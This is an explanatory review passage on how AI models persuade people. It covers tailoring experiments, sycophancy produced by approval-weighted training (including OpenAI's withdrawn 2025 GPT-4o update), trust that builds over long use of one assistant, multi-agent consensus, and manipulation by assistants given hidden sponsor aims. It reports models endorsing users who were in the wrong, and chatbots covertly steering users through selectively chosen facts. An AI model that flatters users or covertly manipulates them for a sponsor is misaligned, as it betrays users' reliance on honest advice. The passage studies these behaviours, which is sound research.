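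The researchers measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company had moved. The total is 0 for identical rankings and 4 for the most different ones. Participants' initial rankings were an average of 2.65 from the AI's.

| | Changed their ranking | Average movement towards the AI's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Style not matched | 40.8% | 1.25 |
| Style matched | 53.3% | 1.22 |
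| Circumstances not used | 35.0% | 0.98 |
| Circumstances used | 59.2% | 1.48 |

When the AI used people's circumstances in its arguments, their rankings clearly moved towards its own. Matching their style did not clearly move their rankings. It seemed to affect how many people changed their ranking, but this effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Neither feature detectably changed how trustworthy, intelligent or likeable people found the AI, although those who received arguments about their circumstances reported feeling more influenced.

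The comparison may understate how much style can matter, however, because participants noticed the style matching much less than the use of their circumstances. On a 7-point scale, style matching raised the impression of a personalised style from 4.7 to 5.2, while using people's circumstances raised the impression of personalised content from 3.4 to 5.6. The evidence that using circumstances had an effect is also mixed. People rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings shifted towards the AI's recommendation by almost the same amount with and without the personal arguments.

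Tailoring seems to have had opposite effects in the flood-barrier and stock experiments, possibly because a person's hobbies are irrelevant to a flood budget, while age and income are relevant to an investment. A 60-year-old, for example, has good reason to consider when she will need her money. But the stock experiment randomly assigned the AI a ranking to defend, and the AI could relate her age to whichever one it was given. The extra persuasion therefore did not come from recommending investments that suited people better.

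Earlier research found clearer cases in which style affected people's opinions of a system but not their behaviour. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Genç and colleagues in which an AI's personality changed how trustworthy and competent people found it, but not how much they donated to charity. Ruijten found that matching a system's style to the user's personality improved its ratings but did not make it more persuasive, while a dominant style was more persuasive but less likeable. Conversation itself may also matter. Jones and colleagues found that conversations changed more minds than one-line hints did, but the conversations also contained arguments.

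### How training can reward agreement

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can arise without anyone intending it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pursuit of human approval, in which a model exploits quirks in how people judge answers instead of improving them.

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning. A model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The score can combine several signals, including correctness and users' approval. Suppose the saver describes her plan to lock away money that she will need in the spring. An honest reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while an agreeable reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and correctness has weight 1 − w, the total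 scores are:

honest reply = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.9 − 0.5w

agreeable reply = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The agreeable reply scores higher whenever w exceeds 0.375, so a modest shift in the weights can change which reply the training rewards. The saver also gives her approval straight after reading the reply, months before she discovers she can't get at her money.

Training for warmth may have a similar effect. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training language models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The warmth experiments described above kept the content of the advice the same, so they could not show whether warmth training makes advice worse.

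### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed its standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

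The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. It also said ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

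OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests to its release process.

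The episode supports the idea that rewarding approval can produce sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and the explanation comes from OpenAI itself. It also doesn't show that users took more bad advice that weekend. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, before withdrawing the update, so people's approval of agreeable replies may have limits.

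### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots side with users and how this affects those users. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on three sets of messages. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

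In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was wrong. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered no, calling the person's intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions such as lying or forging a signature. On general requests for advice, they endorsed the user's actions 48% more than people did, who endorsed 39%. Cheng and colleagues report that overall, AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to be an average of the three results in percentage points, so it doesn't mean 1.49 times as often. The rates exclude replies that did not clearly take a side, and on the general requests the typical model gave clear replies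 to only about 885 of 3,027 questions.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they were the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial systems did. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7, and the table shows how much higher or lower these were with agreeable replies than with critical ones.

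| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

For participants, repairing the relationship could mean apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their behaviour. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

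People also preferred the agreeable AI. In the first and third experiments, they rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. The increases are modest, and people saying they would return is weak evidence of the "dependence" in the paper's title. But these results give developers who optimise for satisfaction a reason to keep the agreeable version.

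The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval, so they compared agreement only with criticism. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, and the results can't show whether someone would have been better off without the chatbot. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants who felt more justified after talking to the agreeable chatbot may have been right.

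### Agreement in a neutral tone

The first of these experiments also tested whether agreement has a stronger effect when the AI sounds human-like. Its 804 participants read replies in either a warm, informal style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect whether people felt justified or wanted to repair the relationship, and it did not significantly change the effect of agreement on either outcome. The only significant difference was in ratings of the AI's integrity, which agreement raised less when the style was human-like.

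This is the most direct evidence that human-likeness does not explain the influence of sycophantic advice. It does not contradict the result for Alex, because Hermann and Alberhasky measured willingness to follow a recommendation against a person's first choice, whereas the sycophantic replies told people they had been right. Someone may need to feel cared for before giving up her preferred fund, but may not need that feeling to accept that an argument was her sister's fault. No experiment has yet varied name, warmth and agreement together on questions with known answers. Such an experiment would show how much each contributes to over-reliance.

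In the second experiment, all 801 participants read replies in the neutral style. The researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the supposed human higher for quality, competence and integrity, and were more willing to return for further advice. As with an AI's personality and donations, the label changed what people thought of the adviser but had no detectable effect on how much the advice influenced them.

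Agreement had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. Many described the agreeable AI as "fair" or "honest", even when it had only repeated their own view. An assistant without a name, personality or emojis can give the same impression, and users who look out only for obvious flattery may not notice that its answers favour their views.

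## The single-partner effect

The single-partner effect is the extra acceptance that advice receives because it comes from one continuing assistant rather than from a stranger or several sources. For example, a saver has used the same assistant for two years, for help with tax forms, recipes and a quarrel with her sister. If it recommends a two-year deposit, she may accept the advice more readily than she would from a chatbot she had never tried, or from one of three she consulted together. The name is a descriptive label, not an established term, and researchers have mostly studied the effect's possible causes one at a time.

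One possible cause is that the saver has seen the assistant give accurate answers before. Another is closeness, which may grow as she talks to the assistant repeatedly and it remembers what she tells it. The effect may also come from the lack of a rival source to contradict the answer. These causes can occur separately. For example, people don't usually feel close to a pocket calculator, even though it has an excellent record, and someone using a chatbot for the first time without a second opinion has no history with it.

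An experiment could separate the effect of a user's history with an assistant from the effect of having no second assistant by giving the same wrong recommendation to several groups of 100 people. Suppose 60 people accept it from an assistant they have used for a year, and 48 accept it from a new one. History then accounts for 12 of the 60. If only 35 people in a third group, also long-term users, accept it when a second assistant recommends something else, the lack of a rival accounts for 25. To divide the 12 between track record and closeness, the researchers would need more groups, such as people whose assistant had been accurate but kept no memory of them between conversations. Existing studies each cover only part of this design, and most measure ratings rather than acceptance of wrong advice.

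### Long use and track record

Jones and colleagues found that a good record made people more likely to follow an assistant when they learned the correct answers, but found no detectable effect when they didn't. Two years of use are therefore not a track record in themselves. Suppose the saver has asked 500 questions and found out whether the answer was right for 50 of them, mostly recipes and spreadsheet formulas. The assistant got 48 of those right, so she thinks it is 96% accurate. If it got only 350 of the other 450 right, its real accuracy is about 80%, and she never found out about 100 of its 102 errors.

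The assistant may also change while its name stays the same. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a company can update a model without its users noticing. One version's track record is then weak evidence about the next, as ChatGPT's users discovered in April 2025, when an update made the model sycophantic.

An assistant with memory also changes in response to its user. Fabes and colleagues argue that a person's 500th conversation is with a meaningfully different chatbot from her tenth, because the chatbot has adapted to her. Their paper offers a theory rather than new data, but it raises a problem for any test of the single-partner effect. If the saver accepts more advice after two years, the reason may be that the advice fits her better. An assistant with a record that she will need cash in the spring can give her a better recommendation than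 one without it, and it would then be reasonable for her to accept more of its advice.

### Five days of relationship advice

The most detailed evidence on repetition and memory comes from Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). It analysed the responses of 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers set the topics, which included what makes a relationship healthy, how people show appreciation and how to set boundaries.

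Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The control group's chatbot kept no information from one day to the next. In the memory group, the chatbot received a summary of all the participant's earlier conversations. In the questionnaire group, it received a summary of the participant's answers to a long survey about their personality, life events and hobbies, which everyone had completed before the experiment. On a 7-point scale of personalisation, the memory group rated its chatbot 0.80 points higher than the control group did, and the questionnaire group rated its chatbot 0.94 points higher.

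After every session, people rated the chatbot and their willingness to take its advice. The table shows how much these ratings rose per session on average in the control group, and how much faster they rose in the memory group.

| Rating | Rise per session, control group | Additional rise per session with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Usefulness | 0.14 | 0.04 |
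| Willingness to take its advice | 0.08 | 0.02 |

None of the additional rises was statistically distinguishable from zero. People grew closer to a chatbot that kept no memory of them from one day to the next about as quickly as they did to one that remembered them. Perceived competence also rose by 0.14 points per session, again with no reliable difference between the groups.

The rises were real but much smaller than the differences between participants. From the first session to the fifth, closeness grew by about 0.6 points in the control group, while participants' starting levels had a standard deviation of about 2.2. Willingness to take advice grew by about 0.3 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

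Memory did not make people more willing to take advice. After the first session, willingness was 0.34 points lower in the memory group than in the control group, and 0.39 points lower in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built any rapport, but this cannot explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers also note that both personalised chatbots had instructions on how to tailor their replies, which may have affected the advice. Willingness rose significantly faster in the questionnaire group than in the control group, but the estimates imply that by the fifth session the questionnaire group was still about 0.19 points below the control group, and the memory group about 0.26 below.

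Everyone in the experiment used an AI, so we can't know how ratings would have changed without one. The topics differed from day to day, and some may have suited a chatbot better than others. People may also have learned to ask better questions, which would have made the chatbot more useful to them and their higher ratings accurate. The analysis excludes the people who didn't complete all five sessions, about one in ten of those who started, and some of them may have been tired of the chatbot.

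### The paperclip test

After the last session, Akbulut and colleagues tested over-reliance directly. They asked participants to list unusual uses for a paperclip and offered 10 cents for each of up to 20 plausible uses, plus $2 if all 20 were plausible. Participants could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. The researchers had chosen ten plausible suggestions, such as hanging holiday ornaments and resetting a router, and ten they considered impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread and extending a wifi signal.

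The memory group included 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, and the questionnaire group included 0.17 more. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 0.4, so they are compatible with no effect and rule out an increase of much more than half a suggestion out of ten. The memory group also included 0.48 more plausible suggestions than the control group. This difference was statistically significant, but the analysis was exploratory and didn't correct for multiple tests. If the effect is real, memory led people to accept more plausible suggestions without detectably increasing how many impossible ones they accepted.

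The test was lenient. The instructions allowed participants to copy suggestions without penalty, so an impossible use counted against them only if the rest of their list was perfect. Some of the uses classed as impossible are also possible. A magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle, and people do pick locks with paperclips, so participants who listed these uses may have known that they work.

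A larger limitation is that everyone saw the same suggestions, whatever their chatbot knew about them. Memory could raise acceptance by making people feel close to an assistant, or by giving it personal facts to use in its arguments. The paperclip test could detect only the effect of closeness. In Rahman and colleagues' stock-market experiment, arguments that used people's age and income moved their rankings further, although they did not find the AI detectably more likeable or trustworthy. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), whom Akbulut and colleagues cite, found that personalising political arguments had only a small effect compared with changing the model's training and rhetorical strategy. The effect of personal facts probably depends on how relevant they are to the decision.

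An assistant's memory may lead people to share more personal details. Software counted these details in participants' messages, and the count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. The memory group did not report more intimate conversations, so people may not have noticed that they were revealing more.

### Trials lasting several weeks

Five short conversations total about an hour and a half, which is little compared with two years. Longer trials have mostly measured liking, loneliness or opinions rather than whether people accept wrong advice.

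*Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing how trust and persuasion develop together. The 242 participants in the Netherlands could request a recipe from a text-based assistant on each of 15 weekdays. The assistant greeted returning users and followed preferences they had given earlier. On days 5, 10 and 15, it also recommended a lemonade from Belvoir, a real but not widely known brand, and participants then completed a survey. The table shows their average ratings on 7-point scales.

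| | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| Attitude to the brand | 4.55 | 4.76 | 4.91 |
| Likelihood of considering the brand | 4.04 | 4.07 | 4.30 |

Trust hardly changed while attitudes to the brand improved, so growing trust cannot explain the average improvement. People may have come to like a name they had seen several times. The experiment cannot rule this out because it had no group that saw the lemonade without the assistant.

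Ischen and colleagues also compared each person with their own average. People who trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10 tended to like the brand more than usual on day 15. This link did not appear between days 5 and 10, or at any point for the likelihood of considering the brand. One significant result among several only weakly supports the idea that trust in an assistant later extends to what it recommends. The number of conversations did not predict trust, but nearly everyone used the assistant almost every day, which left few light users for comparison. The first survey also came after a week of use, so it would have missed any rise in the first few days, when Akbulut and colleagues saw ratings grow.

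In some trials, repeated contact has not brought people closer to a chatbot. Croes and Antheunis (2021) asked people to hold seven conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that worked from handwritten rules, and found that attraction to it fell. Such programs soon repeat themselves, which can bore people, so the result may not apply to current assistants. Kirk and colleagues (2025), as described by Akbulut and colleagues, tested chatbots that tried, to varying degrees, to form a relationship with the user. Access to earlier chats had no detectable effect on how appealing people found the chatbot, though it made them more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

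*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a control group without AI, which other trials often lack. For 21 days, 183 people were asked to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Those who attributed more human traits to it said that it affected their relationships more, but the trial did not randomize how human they considered it, so this link may reflect existing differences between them. The trial's main measures did not cover advice.

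### Four weeks with one model

The Talk2AI project examined whether people change their opinions when they keep talking to the same model. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 770 Italian adults who had four weekly conversations in spring 2025. Each person discussed the same topic throughout, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. They also talked to the same one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, without knowing which model it was.

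After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments out of 100. These ratings typically moved by about 10 points from week to week, and people who began highly convinced rarely became much less so. Yet many participants reported that the conversation had changed their opinion considerably. They may have changed their minds about some details while staying just as sure of their main position, or they may have overstated the change to be polite about the chatbot.

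Conviction mostly didn't weaken over the four weeks, which suggests that a continuing partner doesn't grow steadily more persuasive. But during the first three rounds of each conversation, the platform offered ready-made challenges, such as asking the model whether it was sure, and these may have made people more resistant than they would be at home. People also hold views about climate change more firmly than views about which deposit to choose, so a month of arguments about climate change may be weak evidence of how they would respond to advice about deposits.

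Participants who trusted language models more reported more opinion change, and trust was the strongest predictor of it. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded a susceptible group of people. The study had no group without AI and did not assign trust at random, so the data are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. People who trust language models may also be more willing to tell a researcher that a chatbot changed their mind.

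### Trust that starts high

The main objection to the single-partner effect is that people may trust an assistant from the start and lose that trust only when it fails. Jones and colleagues reached this view after an AI with no track record persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation. A long relationship could then raise that rate by at most 17 points. Akbulut and colleagues write that Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Ischen and colleagues found that trust stayed steady, which also fits the objection.

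Acceptance does not always start so high, though. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, people changed their answers in about half of cases or fewer after advice labelled as coming from an AI. When only half of people accept a stranger's advice, a history with the adviser has more room to make a difference.

An assistant that is new to laboratory participants may still seem familiar, because most have used other chatbots and may bring that experience with them. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 110 people who already used AI companions. Once a week for four weeks, the participants talked to a plain chatbot that the researchers had built. Their views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot. The two sets of views differed at first but began to converge in the third week.

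This suggests that some of the trust people place in a new assistant carries over from an old one. It could also mean that some people rate every chatbot highly and others rate every chatbot poorly. Either way, a study needs to separate several forms of familiarity. The saver is used to chatbots in general, knows one product well, and has a personal history with it, including everything it has stored about her. If she opened the same product on a friend's phone, she would lose only the stored history. An experiment could compare how often people accept identical advice on their own account and on a blank one. None of these trials made that comparison. The control group in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment is the nearest to it, and that group's growing closeness suggests that stored history is not necessary.

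If the saver trusts chatbots in general, she will rely on a new assistant almost as much as on her old one. But if her trust comes from her own history with the old one, she may become more careful whenever she starts again with a new one.

### Trusting people use assistants more

A survey could easily find that long-term users accept more advice, even if long use had no effect on anyone. Suppose 100 trusting people accept 80% of an assistant's recommendations and 100 wary people accept 40%, and neither rate changes with use. If 70 of the trusting people and 30 of the wary ones become long-term users, long-term users will accept 68% of recommendations and everyone else 52%. The 16-point gap comes entirely from who chose to keep using the assistant.

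Some evidence points to this kind of selection. In a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who trusted the chatbot more at the outset became more emotionally dependent on it (Fang and colleagues, 2025, as described by Fabes and colleagues). In Ischen and colleagues' data, people's trust measured in one survey was closely related to their trust in the next, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.87. Trust in an assistant therefore seems to be partly a stable trait that people bring to it.

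Selection can explain why heavy users outside the experiment seem especially trusting, but not why ratings rose in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, which compared the same people on different days. Trust may also lead people to use an assistant more, and good experiences may then increase their trust. Ischen and colleagues looked for both effects, measuring use by the number of conversations, and found neither. However, their participants earned a bonus for daily use, so even distrustful participants had a reason to return.

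### How often people consult a second source

The lack of a competing recommendation matters only to people who consult one source, and good figures on how many do so are hard to find. Usage figures for individual products don't show how many people rely on just one. If 40% of adults use one assistant and 30% use another, the share who use both could be anywhere from zero to 30%. Even people who use both may keep one for work and the other for home, and never ask both the same question.

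Behaviour on a particular question would be more informative. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment on checking, for example, some people opened web pages for every question and others never did. These records show who looks elsewhere but not how doing so affects them, because the people who searched chose to and may already have been more sceptical. A fair test would put search results beside the assistant's answer for a random half of participants.

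Regular use might also make people less inclined to seek advice from other people. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants before and after the five days how comfortable they were seeking advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and a subject-matter expert. By the end, they were most comfortable with the chatbot. The control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking all three kinds of people. In the questionnaire group, comfort with friends and experts stayed about the same.

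Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on survey data seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. But the control group's chatbot, which remembered nothing, was not very convincing as a friend either. The study also measured comfort, not how often participants went on to ask a friend. Guingrich and Graziano found no loss of social health after three weeks with Replika, which gives some reason to doubt that a few days of chatbot advice drives people away from human advisers, although they did not measure advice-seeking.

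### What a second opinion can add

Suppose two assistants each answer 90 of 100 two-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 81 questions, they will disagree on 18, and both will be wrong on one. The saver can accept the answers on which they agree and check only the other 18. This leaves her with one undetected error, instead of the ten she would have if she relied on one assistant. If half of each assistant's errors are shared, they will disagree on only 10 questions and both will be wrong on five. The second assistant still helps her, but much less, because she will now accept five wrong answers on which they agree instead of one.

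Whether a second adviser helps depends as much on how she reacts to its advice as on the arithmetic. It can protect her if she treats disagreement as a warning, but it can mislead her if she uses the second opinion to settle the matter, as shared AI mistakes misled the teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

Hearing from a conflicting source also doesn't guarantee that people will resist an assistant's recommendation. In Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, most people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. This may be because the assistant spoke last and answered questions, while the experts could not reply. A conflicting source that can reply might be more persuasive than written advice.

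A human partner doesn't automatically provide a check either, as Skitka found with pairs in the flight simulator. The second crew member had the same computer, gauges and other tasks as the first, and so could easily miss the same things.

### Several agents with the same opinion

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that having only one source doesn't make people easier to persuade. If it did, adding agents should weaken each one's influence, but the study found something close to the opposite. It analysed 93 people who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. Every group heard the same arguments in the same order, with the script divided among the agents when there were several.

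People rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after talking to the agents. When the agents disagreed with them, people who had talked to three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' position, while those who had talked to one moved 0.16 points away from it. This difference was statistically significant, and it also appeared for one of the two topics when each was analysed separately. Five agents produced no further shift. When the agents agreed with the participant, opinions became more extreme in the five-agent group than in the three-agent group, but neither group differed reliably from people who had talked to one agent.

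Participants reported more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, and some described wanting to belong to the group. Agreement can be good evidence when advisers are independent. If three independent advisers are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions, their unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time, compared with 80% if they are copies of one another. The agents in this experiment shared a script, so three offered no more evidence than one, and people who moved further for three were responding to the number of agents.

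The experiment has several weaknesses. Each group had only about 30 people, and the five-agent group was on average almost seven years younger than the others. A separate host agent led every discussion, so even the people with "one agent" heard two artificial voices. Neither topic had an agreed correct answer, so the results show influence rather than over-reliance. The single agent was also unusually weak, because it recited prepared arguments and added short replies, whereas the chatbots in Jones and colleagues' experiments argued freely and changed many minds by themselves.

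All of the agents in Song and colleagues' study were strangers to the participants, so the study did not test a continuing partner. Its finding rules out a simple version of the single-partner effect, in which one source is always more persuasive than several, but is consistent with a version based on disagreement. The saver's assistant may be persuasive because she hears no objection, rather than because it is her only source. Three assistants that repeated one another would also raise no objection.

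### A dissenting agent

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied whether agents agreed with one another. Their 127 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States joined group chats with three GPT-4o agents. Each person discussed a factual claim and a question of values, and reported their opinion and confidence before the chat and after each of four rounds.

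In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed her and two supported her. The last group also began with one opponent and two supporters, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth. On factual claims, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents were opposed throughout, and least when only one was. On questions of values, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

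Lee and Lee interpret this as a sign that dissent slows people down and makes them think. Their design allows a simpler explanation, that participants had little reason to change their opinions because two agents agreed with them and only one argued against them. The experiment also had no single-agent group, so it cannot show whether three disagreeing agents influence people less than a single assistant does.

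The measure of opinion change counted movement in either direction, so it included people who became surer of their original view when they met opposition. When the analysis took direction into account, the difference between unanimous opposition and gradual switching narrowly missed statistical significance.

However, by the last round, people who had watched the supporters change sides were more confident about factual claims than people who had faced a single opponent throughout. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like growing evidence, even when the information stays the same.

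Participants' written comments suggest that they also judged whether the agents were independent. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and gave more weight to the dissenter. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected a coordinated effort to persuade them and kept their own view. Others became suspicious when agents changed sides without explanation.

To test whether dissent protects users against bad advice, researchers would need to reverse the roles. Two agents would recommend the wrong deposit, and a third would object that the saver needs her money in the spring. A comparison group would hear the wrong recommendation from a single assistant. Researchers would also need cases where the majority is right and the dissenter is wrong. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether users had learned to recognise bad recommendations or had merely become suspicious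 of all of them.

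## Manipulation by an assistant with a hidden aim

Someone who consults only one familiar assistant has no second opinion to make her suspicious. Bad advice can have very different causes, and she sees only the advice.

Suppose the assistant recommends the two-year deposit to the saver although another account would suit her better. This is an honest error if the assistant is using an old table of interest rates that still shows the deposit as the best on the market. It is open persuasion if the assistant says that the bank pays for its recommendations, describes the deposit's rate and withdrawal penalty, and then argues that she should take it. It is manipulation if the bank has secretly arranged for the assistant to push the deposit, and the assistant presents an "impartial comparison" that leaves out the penalty. Manipulation is influence that serves a hidden aim by bypassing or exploiting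 the person's judgement.

The saver may open the same account in all three cases, and the honest error could cost her the most, so manipulation can't be defined by how much money she loses. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a belief or an action. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and gives the other person relevant facts to weigh. Manipulation deliberately weakens or bypasses that weighing. Deception is a type of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The paper also distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If the bank's scheme happened to put the saver in a good account, she would lose no money, but the bank would still have interfered with her decision.

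The hidden aim belongs to the bank, and the program need not have any aim of its own. A hidden aim does not by itself make an assistant manipulative. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Jocelyn Shen and colleagues gave a chatbot some hidden aims that served the user and others that harmed her. An assistant secretly instructed to encourage lonely people to phone a friend might do so by giving them good reasons, which leaves their judgement intact.

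### True facts chosen for a sponsor

An assistant can serve its sponsor without making false statements. Suppose the sponsor's deposit and a rival account each have five strengths and five weaknesses that matter to a saver. The assistant truthfully tells her the deposit's five strengths and the rival's five weaknesses. If she assumes that these are the ten most useful facts, she will conclude that the deposit is clearly better. With all twenty facts, she would have found the two accounts evenly matched.

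True facts selected for a hidden sponsor count as manipulation when the assistant presents them as an impartial comparison. Car dealers choose their facts too, but people discount a dealer's praise because they know what he wants. Every answer leaves things out, and the saver is free to ask about the deposit's weaknesses, but her reasoning holds only if someone chose the facts to help her, and the assistant encouraged her to think so. One test is whether the advice would keep its force if she learned who had chosen the facts and why, and here it would lose most of it. If the assistant named the sponsor first, the same ten facts would be one-sided but open persuasion.

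An assistant could realistically have a hidden aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instructed chatbots to promote certain books. Outright fabrication was rare, and only about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of promoted books than of other books. More often, the chatbots added caveats to the other books or described them in flat, unappealing terms.

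### An argument from four premises

The worry about trusted assistants can be set out as an argument:

1. Users accept much of an assistant's advice without checking it.
2. They cannot tell a mistaken assistant from a deceptive one.
3. Someone other than the user can set the assistant's aim.
4. Users seldom notice when an assistant steers them.

Therefore, a trusted assistant is an effective means of manipulation.

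The experiments on unchecked answers support the opening premise, at least when the stakes are low. The best objection is that people save their checking for important decisions, which are also the ones a sponsor would pay most to influence. Experiments on manipulation can't settle this, because several made checking difficult or impossible. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books. Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window, and invented the funds and supplements on offer. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used imaginary, unnamed products. These results show how steering affects people who have little information beyond what the assistant tells them.

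Students in a study by Jones and colleagues found honest error and instructions to mislead about equally plausible as explanations for an assistant's false statements. A user who rejects a bad answer is safe from it whatever the cause, but the cause matters when she decides what else to doubt. The students did have some sense of the difference between error and deception, since even those who never learned the correct answers rated always-right and always-wrong assistants differently for deceptiveness, although they followed both about equally often.

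Jones and colleagues' last experiment also suggests that insincerity handicaps people more than chatbots. When human advisers defended a false answer they had chosen earlier, they persuaded 43% of their partners in the final conversation. When they defended a false answer against their own view, they persuaded 26%. GPT-5 persuaded 63% with false answers. The human advisers may simply have run out of arguments for a view they didn't hold, but their difficulty could still give listeners a clue that they wouldn't get from a model that argues fluently for whatever position it is given.

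Giving an assistant a hidden aim takes little skill. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, reversed their chatbot's aim by swapping two book titles in its instructions. This doesn't show that anyone does the same to an assistant that millions of people use. How users would respond is a separate question from whether companies or political actors have the access and motive to do it.

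The premise about noticing is the weakest, since more than half of the participants noticed in two of the experiments described below. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a manipulator would have a good opportunity, not that steering changes what people choose.

### Steering towards harmful options

To test this, Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to decisions about either purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop) or emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work). Each scenario described what a hypothetical user needed and offered one good option and three designed to be bad for that user. A harmful purchase might be a cheap pre-order with almost no reviews, or a product whose subscription would eventually exceed the user's budget. Participants rated the options, exchanged at least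 ten turns with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, and rated the options again.

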